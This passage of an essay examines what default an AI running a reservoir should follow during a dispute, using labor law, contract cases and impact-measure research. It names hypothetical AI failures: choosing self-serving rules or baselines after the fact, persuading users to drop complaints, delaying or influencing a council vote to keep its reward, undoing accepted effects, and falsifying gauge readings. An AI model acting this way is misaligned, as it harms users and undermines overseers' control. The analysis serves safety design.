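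Gradual changes are harder to date. Instead of raising the outflow from 4 to 5 at once, the AI could add 0.1 a week for ten weeks. No single step would attract much attention, and by the time users noticed the total, the time limit for objecting to the first steps might have passed. The operator could treat a series of steps in the same direction as one change and start the time limit only after the last one. The AI would then have to go back to 4 if the council took up an objection to any part of the series.

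### Disputes with no uncontested beginning

Some users may have opposed giving an AI control of the gate. The last uncontested state would then be the previous operator's practice, an outflow of 3. If users were already disputing that practice, there may be no uncontested state, or only one so old that nobody would want it back.

The Arlington case suggests falling back on the last agreement, even if one side says it has expired. When there has never been an agreement, the formula doesn't work, so the council should set a provisional outflow before the AI starts work. The council could state that this setting doesn't count in favor of either side and that either can ask for a review.

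The dispute over Ligitan and Sipadan involved an arrangement of this kind. In a 1907 exchange of notes, the United States let a British company keep administering some islands near Borneo, and either government could end the arrangement on twelve months' notice. Indonesia told the court it was temporary and without prejudice to the question of sovereignty. Almost a century later, Malaysia was citing it as evidence that the islands were its own.

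## Does keeping the status quo mean stopping, or carrying on as before?

Suppose everyone accepts that the status quo is the one from week 16, just before the AI raised the outflow to 5 units a week. The AI still doesn't know what to do in week 20. In week 16 the reservoir held 78 units, and the AI was releasing 4 a week while 2 flowed in. The level was falling, so the AI can't keep both the 78 units, which are a state of the world, and the weekly release of 4, which is a *standing practice*. A standing practice is the rule or routine in force at a given date.

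Going back to week 16 could mean three things, and each leads to a different level when the council decides in week 30.

| What the AI restores | Average outflow, weeks 20 to 30 | Water released | Level in week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water level of week 16 | 0.8 | 8 | 78 |
| The level the old practice would have produced by week 30 | 3.6 | 36 | 50 |
| The gate setting of week 16 | 4 | 40 | 46 |

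To return to 78 units, the AI would have to cut users to a fifth of the supply they had accepted, which nobody asked for. Without the second increase, the level would drop by 2 units a week, from 78 to 50 over fourteen weeks. The AI can still reach 50 units by releasing slightly less than 4 a week, which makes up for the four extra units it released before the users objected.

The gap between 50 and 46 is small because the users objected after four weeks. If they had found out in week 26, the level would have been 48, and getting to 50 by week 30 would have required cutting the outflow to 1.5. An AI that goes back to the old setting avoids such a cut and leaves the council to decide whether to recover the lost water. That seems right, because recovering the water also means deciding who gets less of it.

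### Practices that include change

Restoring a practice is harder when it involves regular changes. This problem has come up in American labor law for decades. Once employees have chosen a union, their employer may not change pay or conditions on its own while the two sides negotiate. But if the employer has given a raise every year, it isn't obvious whether paying the next raise or freezing pay keeps the status quo.

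The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that rules on such disputes, expects the company to pay. Lawyers call this the "dynamic status quo". Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Demise of the Past-Practice Defense* (2023) explains that an employer sometimes has to keep making changes to maintain the status quo, and that a change that follows the established pattern doesn't count as a change. The board still enforces this principle. NLRB (2026) summarizes its ruling that an Illinois fire-protection company broke the law by, among other things, ending its yearly appraisals and the raises of $1 to $3 that it customarily gave by about March.

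An AI could also break a practice by doing nothing. If it has opened the gate wider every April for planting, and a dispute about something else begins in March, leaving the gate alone in April would depart from that practice.

But almost any series of past decisions can look like a pattern. The reservoir's AI raised the outflow in week 10 and again in week 16. It could claim that its practice is to add one unit every six weeks, and so raise the outflow to 6 in week 22 and 7 in week 28. The reservoir would then hold 26 units in week 30, ten fewer than if the AI had left the gate at the disputed setting.

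This claim would fail two legal tests. In NLRB v. Katz (1962), an employer had granted merit raises during negotiations and said it had long done so. The Supreme Court distinguished automatic raises from raises "informed by a large measure of discretion". When raises are discretionary, the union can't tell whether the employer has departed from past practice, so the employer has to negotiate. In *Wendt Corporation and Shopmen’s Local Union No. 576* (2023), the NLRB required a practice to occur regularly and often enough that employees could reasonably expect it to continue. The AI chose both increases in the outflow at its own discretion, and two increases would hardly meet the standard for regularity.

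### Which rule was the AI following?

Wendt Corporation temporarily laid off ten employees in February 2018, while negotiating a first contract with their union. It pointed to earlier layoffs in 2001, 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2015 and said it had always laid people off when work ran short. The National Labor Relations Board initially counted only the temporary layoffs of 2001 and 2009, and considered two in seventeen years far too few to establish a practice. A federal appeals court sent the case back in 2022 because the board hadn't adequately explained why it left out the others. The board ruled against the company again in 2023, finding that it had not shown a regular and frequent practice of layoffs.

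The company and the board described the same events differently. The layoffs look sporadic when listed by date, but they might look consistent when viewed as a response to slow business.

The reservoir records are ambiguous in a similar way. Between weeks 10 and 16 the AI released 4 units a week while 2 flowed in. It may have been following the rule "release 4" or the rule "release twice the inflow". The records fit both, because the inflow never changed. Let L_t be the level in week t, q_t the inflow and u_t the outflow, so that

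L_(t+1) = L_t + q_t − u_t

Suppose a dry spell halves the inflow to 1 from week 20 onward. If the practice was u_t = 4, the reservoir loses 3 units a week and holds 36 in week 30. If it was u_t = 2q_t, the reservoir loses only 1 a week and holds 56. An AI that chooses between these rules after the dispute has begun can choose whichever suits it. The operator should therefore require the AI to write down each rule when it adopts it, along with the measurements the rule depends on. Users could then check whether the AI had released twice the inflow, which would be impossible if the rule were to release whatever seemed best.

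Many AI systems don't follow a rule that can be written down this way. A trained controller might set the gate from hundreds of measurements, and under the Katz test nearly everything it does would be discretionary. One remedy is to use the average outflow over the last uncontested weeks, but the gate would then no longer respond to the weather. Another is to run a copy of the system from before the dispute during the wait, which no employer could do with a manager. The copy would exercise no new discretion, and an outside engineer could rerun it to check its decisions. But the system from before week 16 chose the second increase, and the copy might well choose it again, so the operator would have to cap its outflow at 4.

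### Who gets to rely on a practice

The NLRB has changed its position on how much discretion a practice may include. In 2017 it ruled in favor of Raytheon, a defense company that had adjusted its employees' benefits every year from 2001 to 2012 and did so again in 2013. The board held, by three votes to two, that an employer's action isn't a change if it is similar in kind and degree to what the employer did before. The Wendt decision overruled that holding.

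The board also confirmed in Wendt that an employer can't justify a change by citing what it did before its employees had a union, because it had no duty to bargain then. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that ran the reservoir for a year before users had any procedure for objecting. Nobody had a chance to contest what it did that year, so it shouldn't cite that as a reason to keep making changes.

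A companion case dealt with contracts that let management decide certain matters on its own. According to the NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers’ Duty to Bargain Before Changing Terms* (2023), an employer can't keep using that freedom after the contract expires on the grounds that it has become a practice. If it could, unions would be reluctant to grant the freedom. Water users may likewise be happy to let an AI experiment with the gate for a season, but not if the experimenting becomes the status quo as soon as they object to a result.

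These rules may not last. Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the board gained a third Republican member, by custom enough to overrule Biden-era precedents, and that those on bargaining obligations are among the likely ones to be reconsidered. Existing precedents bind employers until the board replaces them. The idea of a dynamic status quo is at less risk, since the board accepted it in both Raytheon and Wendt, which differed over how much discretion it covers.

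### When the old practice no longer makes sense

A practice that worked for years can become unreasonable within days. In September 2019, MAPS Hotels agreed to buy fifteen American luxury hotels from AB Stable for $5.8 billion. AB Stable promised that until the sale went through, it would run the business only in the ordinary course, consistent with past practice in all material respects. When the pandemic came, AB Stable closed two hotels, cut services sharply at the others, and laid off or furloughed thousands of employees. MAPS refused to complete the purchase.

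In AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels (2020), a Delaware judge held that the seller had broken its promise. The seller argued that it had responded to the pandemic as any sensible hotel owner would. But the contract's standard was the hotels' own past practice, with no exception for reasonable departures. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021. The seller had asked for the buyer's consent only after changing how it ran the hotels. The court noted that it could have asked first, and that the buyer was not allowed to refuse unreasonably.

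A severe drought in week 24 would put the AI in a similar position. If its instruction is to follow past practice, even a sensible cut in the outflow breaks it. The instruction is this strict because the AI controls the gate and would otherwise also judge what is sensible. The strictness becomes dangerous if nobody is available to consent to a departure. An operator could name an official who can approve one within hours, and could write foreseeable exceptions into the instruction, such as a smaller release whenever the inflow falls below 1.

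The courts let the buyer back out of the deal, but they didn't order the seller to keep the hotels open during a pandemic. An operator could similarly let an AI take emergency measures to prevent serious harm, but require it to report them as departures from the practice. The council could then reverse the measures, and the AI couldn't later cite them as part of how it normally runs the reservoir.

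### Two meanings of "no action"

Officials have also had to decide what counts as doing nothing. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US federal agency planning a major project must study alternatives, usually by comparing them with "no action". In 1981 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality explained in its *Forty Most Asked Questions* that the phrase has two meanings. If the proposal is for something new, such as a dam, no action means not building it. If an agency is revising the plan for land it already manages, no action means continuing its present management. The council thought comparing a new plan with no management at all would be pointless.

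By this reasoning, no action means not building a second reservoir if the AI has only proposed it, but it means running an existing reservoir as before. The disputed increase is harder to classify, because the AI would call it part of normal management and the users would call it a new project that should have waited for approval. If the users are right, no action means an outflow of 4.

Under the guidance, agencies were also to include what other people would predictably do if the agency took no action. If the AI shut the gate and farmers pumped groundwater instead, an honest account of the effects of "doing nothing" would include the falling water table.

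This guidance has less legal support than it used to, because in 2025 the council repealed the regulations that the guidance interpreted. The Act has mentioned a no-action alternative since a 2023 amendment, but it doesn't define the phrase for a program that is already running.

### Defining the default action

Researchers who design impact measures face a more precise version of this problem. They need a *default policy*, which specifies what the AI does by default in every state it might encounter. They use this policy to estimate what would have happened without the AI, both for the inaction baseline that starts at deployment and for the one that restarts at every step, so a badly chosen default distorts both baselines.

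Krakovna and colleagues use the no-op, but point out that inaction can be defined in other ways. In an earlier paper, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein imagined a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from an AI that is present and does nothing, because an AI's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, farmers might stop checking the dam because they assume the AI is watching it.

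Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the job. A cleaning robot can usually stop wherever it is, but a car needs continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues show how this undermines the penalty with the example of an AI driving on a winding road, where the default outcome at any point is a crash. If the AI spills coffee in the car, it incurs no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A disastrous default can make almost any conduct look harmless. If the reservoir's gate swung fully open whenever the AI switched off, an AI that let the level fall to 20 units would appear to have saved those 20 units.

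Imagining that the AI had never acted doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues consider an AI that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Because the car is already moving at the start, it would also crash if the AI never acted.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that "following the road" would be a better default for the car, but they expect such defaults to be hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues propose that experts design a policy known to be safe, but admit that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider safe defaults for continuous control an open problem that researchers have to solve before impact penalties can be useful in such settings.

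Even a good default for measuring impact may be a poor instruction for an AI that is waiting for a decision. Replying to a comment on Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, who posts as Vika, wrote that a baseline should describe what happens by default, which may not be what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects that the AI didn't cause. An AI that has to set a gate for ten weeks needs an instruction about what it should do, and the people affected need a reason to accept that instruction. The table compares several possible defaults, assuming an inflow of 2 units a week and a gate that lets out 10 units a week when fully open.

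| Default action from week 20 | Outflow per week | Level in week 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off, with a gate that fails shut | 0 | 86 |
| Switch off, with a gate that fails open | 10 until empty | 0 |
| Leave the gate alone | 5 | 36 |
| Continue the last accepted instruction | 4 | 46 |
| Use a fallback that matches outflow to inflow | 2 | 66 |
| Do what people expected | 4 or 5 | 46 or 36 |

### Switching off or leaving the controls alone

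If the AI switches off, the result depends on the hardware. A gate that closes when it loses its control signal leaves 86 units in week 30, and one that stays where it is leaves 36. That 50-unit difference is much larger than the difference the users are arguing about. It may depend on whether an engineer fitted a spring to the gate years ago, probably for floods or power cuts rather than a dispute over water.

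Switching off the AI is still the right response if the AI itself is the danger, for instance because it has been falsifying the gauge readings, but someone else then has to take over the gate at once. Anyone who orders the AI to stop without a replacement is also deciding what happens to the water, whether or not they realize it.

Leaving the controls alone can be just as dangerous as switching off. In an example from Vika's post, an AI accelerates a car along a straight road, and the car then keeps a constant speed by default. There is a red light ahead and a pedestrian is crossing. If the AI does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian. Accelerating was safe only because the AI could brake later. Similarly, an outflow of 5 might have been reasonable for a few weeks if the AI meant to lower it again in week 22. Freezing the gate in week 20 would keep the outflow at 5 until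 week 30.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, where possible, rather than abandon it partway, because a half-finished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. An AI that runs a reservoir is always partway through something, so before stopping it would need to know what to finish, such as the current irrigation round.

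### Continuing the last accepted instruction

The AI could instead keep following the last instruction that people had accepted. For the reservoir, this means restoring the gate setting from week 16. People had lived with that instruction and knew roughly what it did, but they had no such experience with the gate suddenly closing.

This default also works for systems that control nothing physical. Suppose an AI that decides who qualifies for housing benefit has recently tightened its criteria, and an appeals panel will rule on the change in two months. If the AI switched off, nobody would receive a payment. If it left its settings alone, the stricter criteria would continue to exclude people. If it followed the last accepted instruction, it would assess claims by the old criteria, including new claims from people who weren't in the records when the dispute began. The practice would stay the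 same even though the list of recipients changed every week.

A default of following accepted instructions needs a backup, because an accepted instruction can be unsafe in conditions that nobody considered when accepting it. Releasing 4 units a week was fine with 78 units in the reservoir, but it might not be fine with 15. Instructions can also be incomplete. The users may never have told the AI what to do if a gauge failed, since the AI had always handled such problems itself.

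### A fallback designed in advance

Engineers of automated cars have designed such a backup. SAE International, a vehicle standards body, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car may have to steer, brake and look for a safe place to pull over before it can stop safely, so engineers have to plan those actions beforehand.

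The reservoir's fallback could be to match the outflow to the inflow. This would keep the level at 66, and the AI would need only two gauges to do it. But it would favor those who wanted to save water. They would get most of what they wanted, while users would get 2 units a week, half of what they had accepted. A different fallback, such as a guaranteed release of 3, would favor the users.

Once a parked car is safely off the road, it can usually stay there without much consequence until someone collects it. A reservoir has no such resting state, because either the water level or the supply to users has to change. A fallback that is fine for an afternoon may ruin a crop over ten weeks. It therefore makes sense to use the fallback for faults and emergencies, with a time limit, and not as the normal way to wait for a council's decision.

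The two can work together. Suppose that before the AI started work, the council had approved a rule to release only as much water as flowed in whenever the level fell to 50. With the outflow back at 4 from week 20, the reservoir would reach 50 in week 28. The AI would then release 2 a week for the last two weeks, leaving the council with 50 units instead of 46. Users would get their accepted supply for eight of the ten weeks.

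### What people expected the AI to do

In an online discussion of what makes an event feel like an impact, Rohin Shah, who led the research on reading preferences from the starting state, suggested another comparison, between what an agent does and what people expected it to do. He used traffic as an example. If the default at every moment is that other drivers do nothing, they would all have fallen unconscious at the wheel and you would be stuck among the wrecks, so they have an enormous effect on you just by continuing to drive. If the default is that they never left home, the roads would be empty, and their presence counts as an impact because it stops you from driving at 120 miles an hour. But people expect other drivers to drive normally, so by Shah's standard normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who lost consciousness would have a large one.

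This standard handles the reservoir case better than switching off does. Users expect water to come through the gate, so closing it would rightly count as a major intervention. The standard also explains why someone can have a strong effect by stopping, as the fire-protection company did when it stopped giving raises.

Another participant objected that people's expectations are counterfactual, since one has to work out what would have happened if the world had unfolded as expected. Expectations are also hard to elicit, and one person may have conflicting ones. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code. He had offered it as an account of what people find impactful, and said he had no strong opinion on the best baseline for preventing catastrophes.

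In a dispute, people with opposing interests have conflicting expectations. Some users will say they expected an outflow of 4 because they had received it for six weeks without trouble. Others may have noticed the second increase at once and planned around 5. Each group also has an incentive to exaggerate what it expected once it knows the AI will act on the answer.

The labor cases suggest a way around this. Under the regularity test, the board judges what employees *could reasonably expect* by examining how often and how consistently the employer had acted in the past, so no one has to report a state of mind. Applying the test to the reservoir would mean relying on the records and giving little weight to either group's account. Six weeks at 4 is a short history, but it is longer than four weeks at 5, and nobody contested it.

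If an AI announces in week 19 that it will raise the outflow to 6 in week 22, people may also come to expect that, and some will prepare for it. But if users object, the AI shouldn't be allowed to carry out the plan just because its own announcement led people to expect it. Otherwise an AI could justify any change by announcing it early.

In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner, who introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline with colleagues, suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default, to capture what should normally happen. A simple model trained on the reservoir's records could learn to open the gate in April and to release less in a dry week, without anyone writing those rules. Its training data would need to end at week 16, because a model trained on all twenty weeks would also learn the disputed increase. But sixteen weeks is less than a full year, so the model would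 have no data for the remaining seasons.

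## What if the AI compares the world with one in which it never acted?

The choice of default action matters most for the inaction counterfactual, s_t^(0), because the imagined AI repeats that action at every step from its first day. If the reservoir's gate stays at 3 throughout, the imagined level falls from 80 units in week 20 to 70 by week 30. This baseline falls with the reservoir's ordinary decline, so an AI that uses it doesn't have to keep the level at the original 100 units.

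### Never switched on, or switched on and idle

The idea goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), in which Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to make even a very powerful AI with a crude goal safe. Like the later penalty formulas, theirs subtracts a weighted penalty for impact, R, from the AI's score on its goal. They measure R by comparing the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They make this a real possibility by sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Call the signal's arrival X and its failure ¬X. The builders can make X almost certain, because the world given ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is. The AI should keep the world given X similar to the world given ¬X.

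Later researchers mostly use a version in which the AI exists in both worlds but takes the default action at every step in the imagined one. Naiff and Goel write the imagined world's state after t steps as s_t^(0) = T_∅^t(s_0). Here T_∅ moves the world forward one step under the default action, and the formula applies it t times, starting from s_0.

The two versions can give very different answers for infrastructure. If nobody had switched on the reservoir's AI, the previous human operator would presumably have kept running the gate. Suppose the operator would also have raised the outflow to 4 in week 10, for the planting season. The reservoir would then have held 50 units in week 30, not 70.

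Armstrong and Levinstein note a similar difficulty in a footnote. If the start signal failed, people would probably try to turn the AI on again, so the AI would have to disregard those later attempts. With the idle version, the operator doesn't have to guess what a replacement would have done. But the comparison is then with a gate that nobody touches for thirty weeks, which no town would have put up with.

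### Changes that happen in both worlds

The main attraction of this baseline is that it removes the reason for interference that came with the starting state. Let q_k be the inflow in week k and u_k the outflow. The actual level and the imagined level in week t are

L_t = L_0 + Σ(q_k − u_k)

L_t^(0) = L_0 + Σ(q_k − 3)

and subtracting the first from the second gives

L_t^(0) − L_t = Σ(u_k − 3)

The inflow cancels out, so the AI's penalty depends only on its extra releases, the 14 units that separate 66 from 80. If a drought halves the inflow, both levels fall by the same amount and the penalty doesn't change. The same is true if farmers divert more of the stream for a reason unrelated to the AI, such as higher crop prices.

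Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a precise test for interference. The test removes the agent's reward for its task, leaving only the part that concerns side effects. If some policy then scores higher than the default policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. With a penalty of β · d, the inaction counterfactual passes this test. An AI that does nothing from the start stays exactly on the baseline, so d is 0 at every step, and no policy can do better than a penalty of zero. The paper proves a similar result for its own, more elaborate measure in worlds without chance events.

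However, the guarantee applies from week 0. By week 20 the AI has acted, the reservoir is 14 units below the baseline, and leaving the gate at 3 from then on would not close the gap. The AI can narrow the gap by releasing less water, but also by stopping a farmer from diverting water upstream, because the farmer still takes that water in the imagined world. So an AI that already has a gap to close has a reason to interfere.

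### Paying back the water

To reach the baseline by week 30, the AI has to raise the level from 66 to 70. Ten weeks of inflow bring 20 units, so it can release 16.

| Average outflow, weeks 20 to 30 | Water released | Level in week 30 | Distance from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 36 | 34 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 24 |
| 3 | 30 | 56 | 14 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 70 | 0 |

One can also work this out from the users' side. With the gate at 3, they would have received 90 units over 30 weeks. They have already received 74 by week 20, which leaves 16.

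An average of 1.6 a week is about half of what users received before the AI changed anything. Users objected to an increase that had released four extra units, but the AI would respond by withholding enough to cancel both those four and the ten from the first increase, which everybody had accepted.

The weekly penalty also gives the AI a reason to close the gap early. Ignoring its reward for supplying water, the AI minimizes the penalty by shutting the gate for four weeks, releasing 1 unit in the fifth and then 3 a week. It still releases 16 units in total, but some crops might not survive the first month.

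The amount to recover grows with the AI's time in service. At a larger reservoir, an AI that had released one extra unit a week for two years would have to recover 104 units, even if the dispute was only about last week's setting. Naiff and Goel object that an agent using this baseline would reverse its actions as far as possible, without considering the harm the reversal may do. They see little problem with undoing recent, temporary effects, but warn that reversing old changes could hurt people who have since made decisions based on them.

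An operator could limit the damage by starting the imagined inaction in week 16 instead of week 0. The AI would then aim for the 50 units that the old practice would have left in week 30, and would return only the water from the disputed increase. The week 16 date comes from the last uncontested state, so the operator would still have to decide which change is in dispute.

### Which effects should the AI undo?

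Krakovna and colleagues illustrate offsetting with a vase that will break when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent receives a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, as agents in their simulations did.

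Lindner and colleagues call this undesirable offsetting because it cancels the purpose of the task. They trace it to designers rewarding a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt, because they can't list every consequence that made the task worth doing. Desirable offsetting cancels a harmful side effect of a step the AI had to take to complete the task, as when it closes a door it opened to leave the house.

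Cutting off farmers who planted for the extra water looks like undesirable offsetting, similar to putting the vase back on the belt. If the higher outflow has also been washing away a footpath below the dam, repairing the path would be desirable offsetting.

But the distinction depends on what the task was for, and the parties may disagree about that. A farmer will say the AI's job was to supply water and the falling level is a by-product. Someone who fishes in the reservoir may say the AI's job was to look after the reservoir, and the extra supply was a mistake it ought to correct. The council has to settle more or less this question, so the AI can't rely on an answer while it waits.

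### Protecting finished tasks through the reward

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction counterfactual, allowing all offsetting, and using the task reward to protect whatever the agent was supposed to achieve. In the vase example, the designer would give a reward of 1 at every step while the vase is intact, not just once when the agent takes it off the belt. If the agent put the vase back, it would lose all the later rewards. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a task reward can't cover everything an agent should avoid, but they think it's reasonable to expect the reward to specify which effects are part of the task.

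The reservoir's operator could reward the AI for each week in which users receive at least 4 units. This would protect the first increase, but the AI could still offset the second. The reward would have to be large, because each unit withheld in the first week of the wait reduces the AI's penalties by 10β, as under the starting-state baseline. The weekly reward must therefore exceed 40β to ensure that the water keeps flowing.

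Lindner and colleagues raise three objections, all of which apply here. The states that follow a completed task can also have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore those effects. An AI that is rewarded with more than 40β a week for an outflow of 4 might keep it there while fish die in the shrinking reservoir.

Many tasks also have no finished state that an AI could be rewarded for reaching. Running a reservoir never ends, so the operator has to pick a standard, such as 4 units a week. In a dispute over water, any standard favours somebody.

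Their remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off. This is the most serious of the three objections for an AI that is waiting for a collective decision. If the council might order an outflow of 3, the AI stands to lose its weekly reward, so it has a reason to delay or influence the vote. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that researchers need a new baseline that allows only desirable offsetting.

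### How the two worlds drift apart

So far, the level of the imagined reservoir has been easy to calculate. If the inflow was the same in both worlds, the operator can add the AI's 14 extra units to the 66 on the gauge and get 80, without any record of the weather. This works only if the AI's actions haven't changed anything else.

A fuller reservoir has a larger surface and loses more to evaporation, so the true figure is probably a little under 80. Storms can make a bigger difference. Suppose the reservoir holds at most 100 units and a storm in week 20 brings 40 at once. The actual reservoir, at 66, and the imagined one, at 80, would both fill up and spill the rest. There would then be no gap between them, but an AI that simply adds up its past releases would keep withholding 14 units from users.

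People's behaviour also diverges. If the AI had never touched the gate, users would have had no second increase to object to, and the council would have nothing to decide in week 30. This doesn't matter if the deviation measure covers only the water level. But a broader measure would count the dispute as an effect of the AI, and the AI could then reduce its penalty by persuading users to withdraw their complaint.

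Over longer periods even trivial differences can grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice rather than Bob, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as a high impact, since any number of small things could have swung such an election. Their remedy is to describe each world by a very long list of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to compare the probabilities of these features:

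R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is the list of values that describes world w. If nobody can predict which candidate the apricots will help, Alice's chances are about the same with and without the AI, and the penalty is close to zero.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Coarse features such as the weather can still depend on tiny disturbances, and an advanced AI may do better with finer features of its own. A more capable AI can also trace more of the world's differences to its own actions, so it incurs penalties for ordinary work. A large weight on the penalty will make it do nothing, while a small weight may let it do real damage unless the deviation measure can distinguish a slight change in an afternoon's weather from a hurricane.

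Averaging over possible worlds can also make the AI interfere again. Suppose the inflow during the wait is 2 units a week in nine years out of ten and zero in the tenth. If the AI stayed idle, the reservoir would hold 70 units in week 30 of a normal year and 50 in a dry one, or 68 on average. If the AI uses the average as its baseline and the year turns out dry, it can't reach 68 even with the gate shut, so it releases nothing to users. If it uses the dry-year figure, it can release 16 units as before.

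Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate this point with a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't interfere in that one case, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other nine. The researchers would therefore compare the agent's effects with a world in which the same chance events happen, although they don't see how to do this outside a simulation. For the reservoir, an operator can approximate this by entering the measured inflow into the calculation each week, but that won't help with chance events that the AI may itself have changed.

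### Forests that nobody cut down

Nobody can observe a counterfactual, and forest carbon credits show how large the errors in estimating one can be. Under a scheme called REDD+, projects that protect tropical forests can sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they keep out of the air. The developer calculates the number of credits by forecasting how much forest people would have cleared without the project and comparing this with how much they actually cleared.

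West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 such projects in six countries. Many developers had forecast deforestation by extrapolating from past trends, and the forecasts typically stayed fixed for ten years. The researchers instead compared each site with a *synthetic control*, a combination of unprotected areas where deforestation had previously followed the same course as at the site. Only six of the 26 sites in their final sample showed some evidence of reduced deforestation relative to these controls.

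For the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. If the synthetic controls replaced the forecasts, 5.5 million of those credits, about 6 percent, would have represented real reductions. These figures come from a preprint. The version published in *Science*, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023), also reports that most sites had not significantly reduced deforestation.

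The carbon-credit industry disputed this. Verra, which had certified the projects, published *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) on its website, calling the conclusions "patently unreliable". Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom sat on an advisory group at Verra, gave a more detailed rebuttal in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They argued that the synthetic controls were poor matches for the project areas. For one project in dense Congolese rainforest, three of the four control areas lay in savanna woodland.

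By their stricter tests, 24 of the 30 controls failed. They also found that removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven project areas. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. But when they corrected what they considered two calculation errors, the share of genuine credits rose only from 6.1 to 9.8 percent.

Later work has mostly supported the charge that projects claimed too much, though its findings are more favourable to the projects themselves. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. West is a co-author, so this isn't a wholly independent check. In its analysis, 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided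 deforestation as the evaluations supported.

Inside the project areas, the global satellite maps that Swinfield and colleagues tested showed at least as much deforestation as the projects' own maps. Critics had blamed the global maps for missing some of the clearing, but Swinfield and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to unrealistic modelling and to the reference areas developers had based their forecasts on. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, so people were more likely to clear them.

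Another objection was that the evaluations left out unmeasured local causes of deforestation. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) calculated how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain the overclaiming. Of 23 projects, five had claimed less than they achieved. A hidden cause as influential as travel time to the nearest town, the strongest measured cause, would have brought the estimates up to the claims for only five more. The paper puts overclaiming at 3.9 times, well below 10.7, though for a smaller set of projects. According to the German research centre iDiv, Tang and colleagues found in 2025 that only about one in eight tradable credits represented a real reduction.

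The independent estimates agree that the developers' forecasts were too high on the whole, but disagree widely about by how much. A council could accept such evidence when judging the AI's past conduct. An AI would find it much harder to set a gate by it, because any error in the baseline directly changes how much water users receive.

An AI that calculates its own baseline is also in much the same position as the forest developers. The lower it estimates the water level would have been if it had never acted, the more water it can release without penalty, so an AI rewarded for supplying water gains by assuming that its human predecessor would have opened the gate wide. Somebody else should therefore make the estimate, and should update it with measured inflow instead of fixing it in advance. If there is a similar reservoir without an AI, it could serve as a control, but as the savanna example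 shows, somebody should check how similar it really is.

### A baseline for judging, not for steering

American regulators routinely use this kind of baseline. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis, tells agencies to measure the costs and benefits of a proposed rule against their best assessment of the world without it. The office revised the circular in 2023, but a January 2025 executive order directed it to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. Under that text, agencies should allow for changes in markets and other regulations when they set the baseline. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice significantly affects the results, agencies should consider using more than one.

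An agency makes this comparison to decide whether to issue a rule. It doesn't have to push the country back to the baseline afterwards, so offsetting doesn't arise. The council could use the inaction counterfactual in the same way. In week 30, it would help the members to know that the reservoir would have held about 70 units if the AI had left the gate alone, and about 50 if it had made only the first increase. An engineer could give them both figures, with error ranges, without the AI withholding any water to reach them.

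## What changes when the comparison restarts at every step?

The stepwise-inaction baseline, s_t^(t-1), restarts the comparison each week from the reservoir's actual state a week earlier, including the results of everything the AI had done by then. The engineer then calculates what the level would be now if the AI had left the gate alone since. For week 30, this means simulating one week of inaction, whereas the inaction counterfactual requires simulating all thirty.

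Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this baseline as part of *attainable utility preservation*. They expect designers to give agents faulty rewards and correct them later, so they want an agent to stay able to pursue goals other than its current one. Their penalty compares an action a with doing nothing, written ∅, in the same state s:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

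Here Q_i is the reward the agent could expect on the i-th of several other goals if it took the action now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. If the agent does nothing, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero.

The table applies the same comparison to the reservoir, in units of water, for the four weeks after the second increase.

| Week | Actual level | Level with the gate left alone in the latest week | Difference | Level had the AI never acted | Difference |
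|---|---|---|---|---|---|
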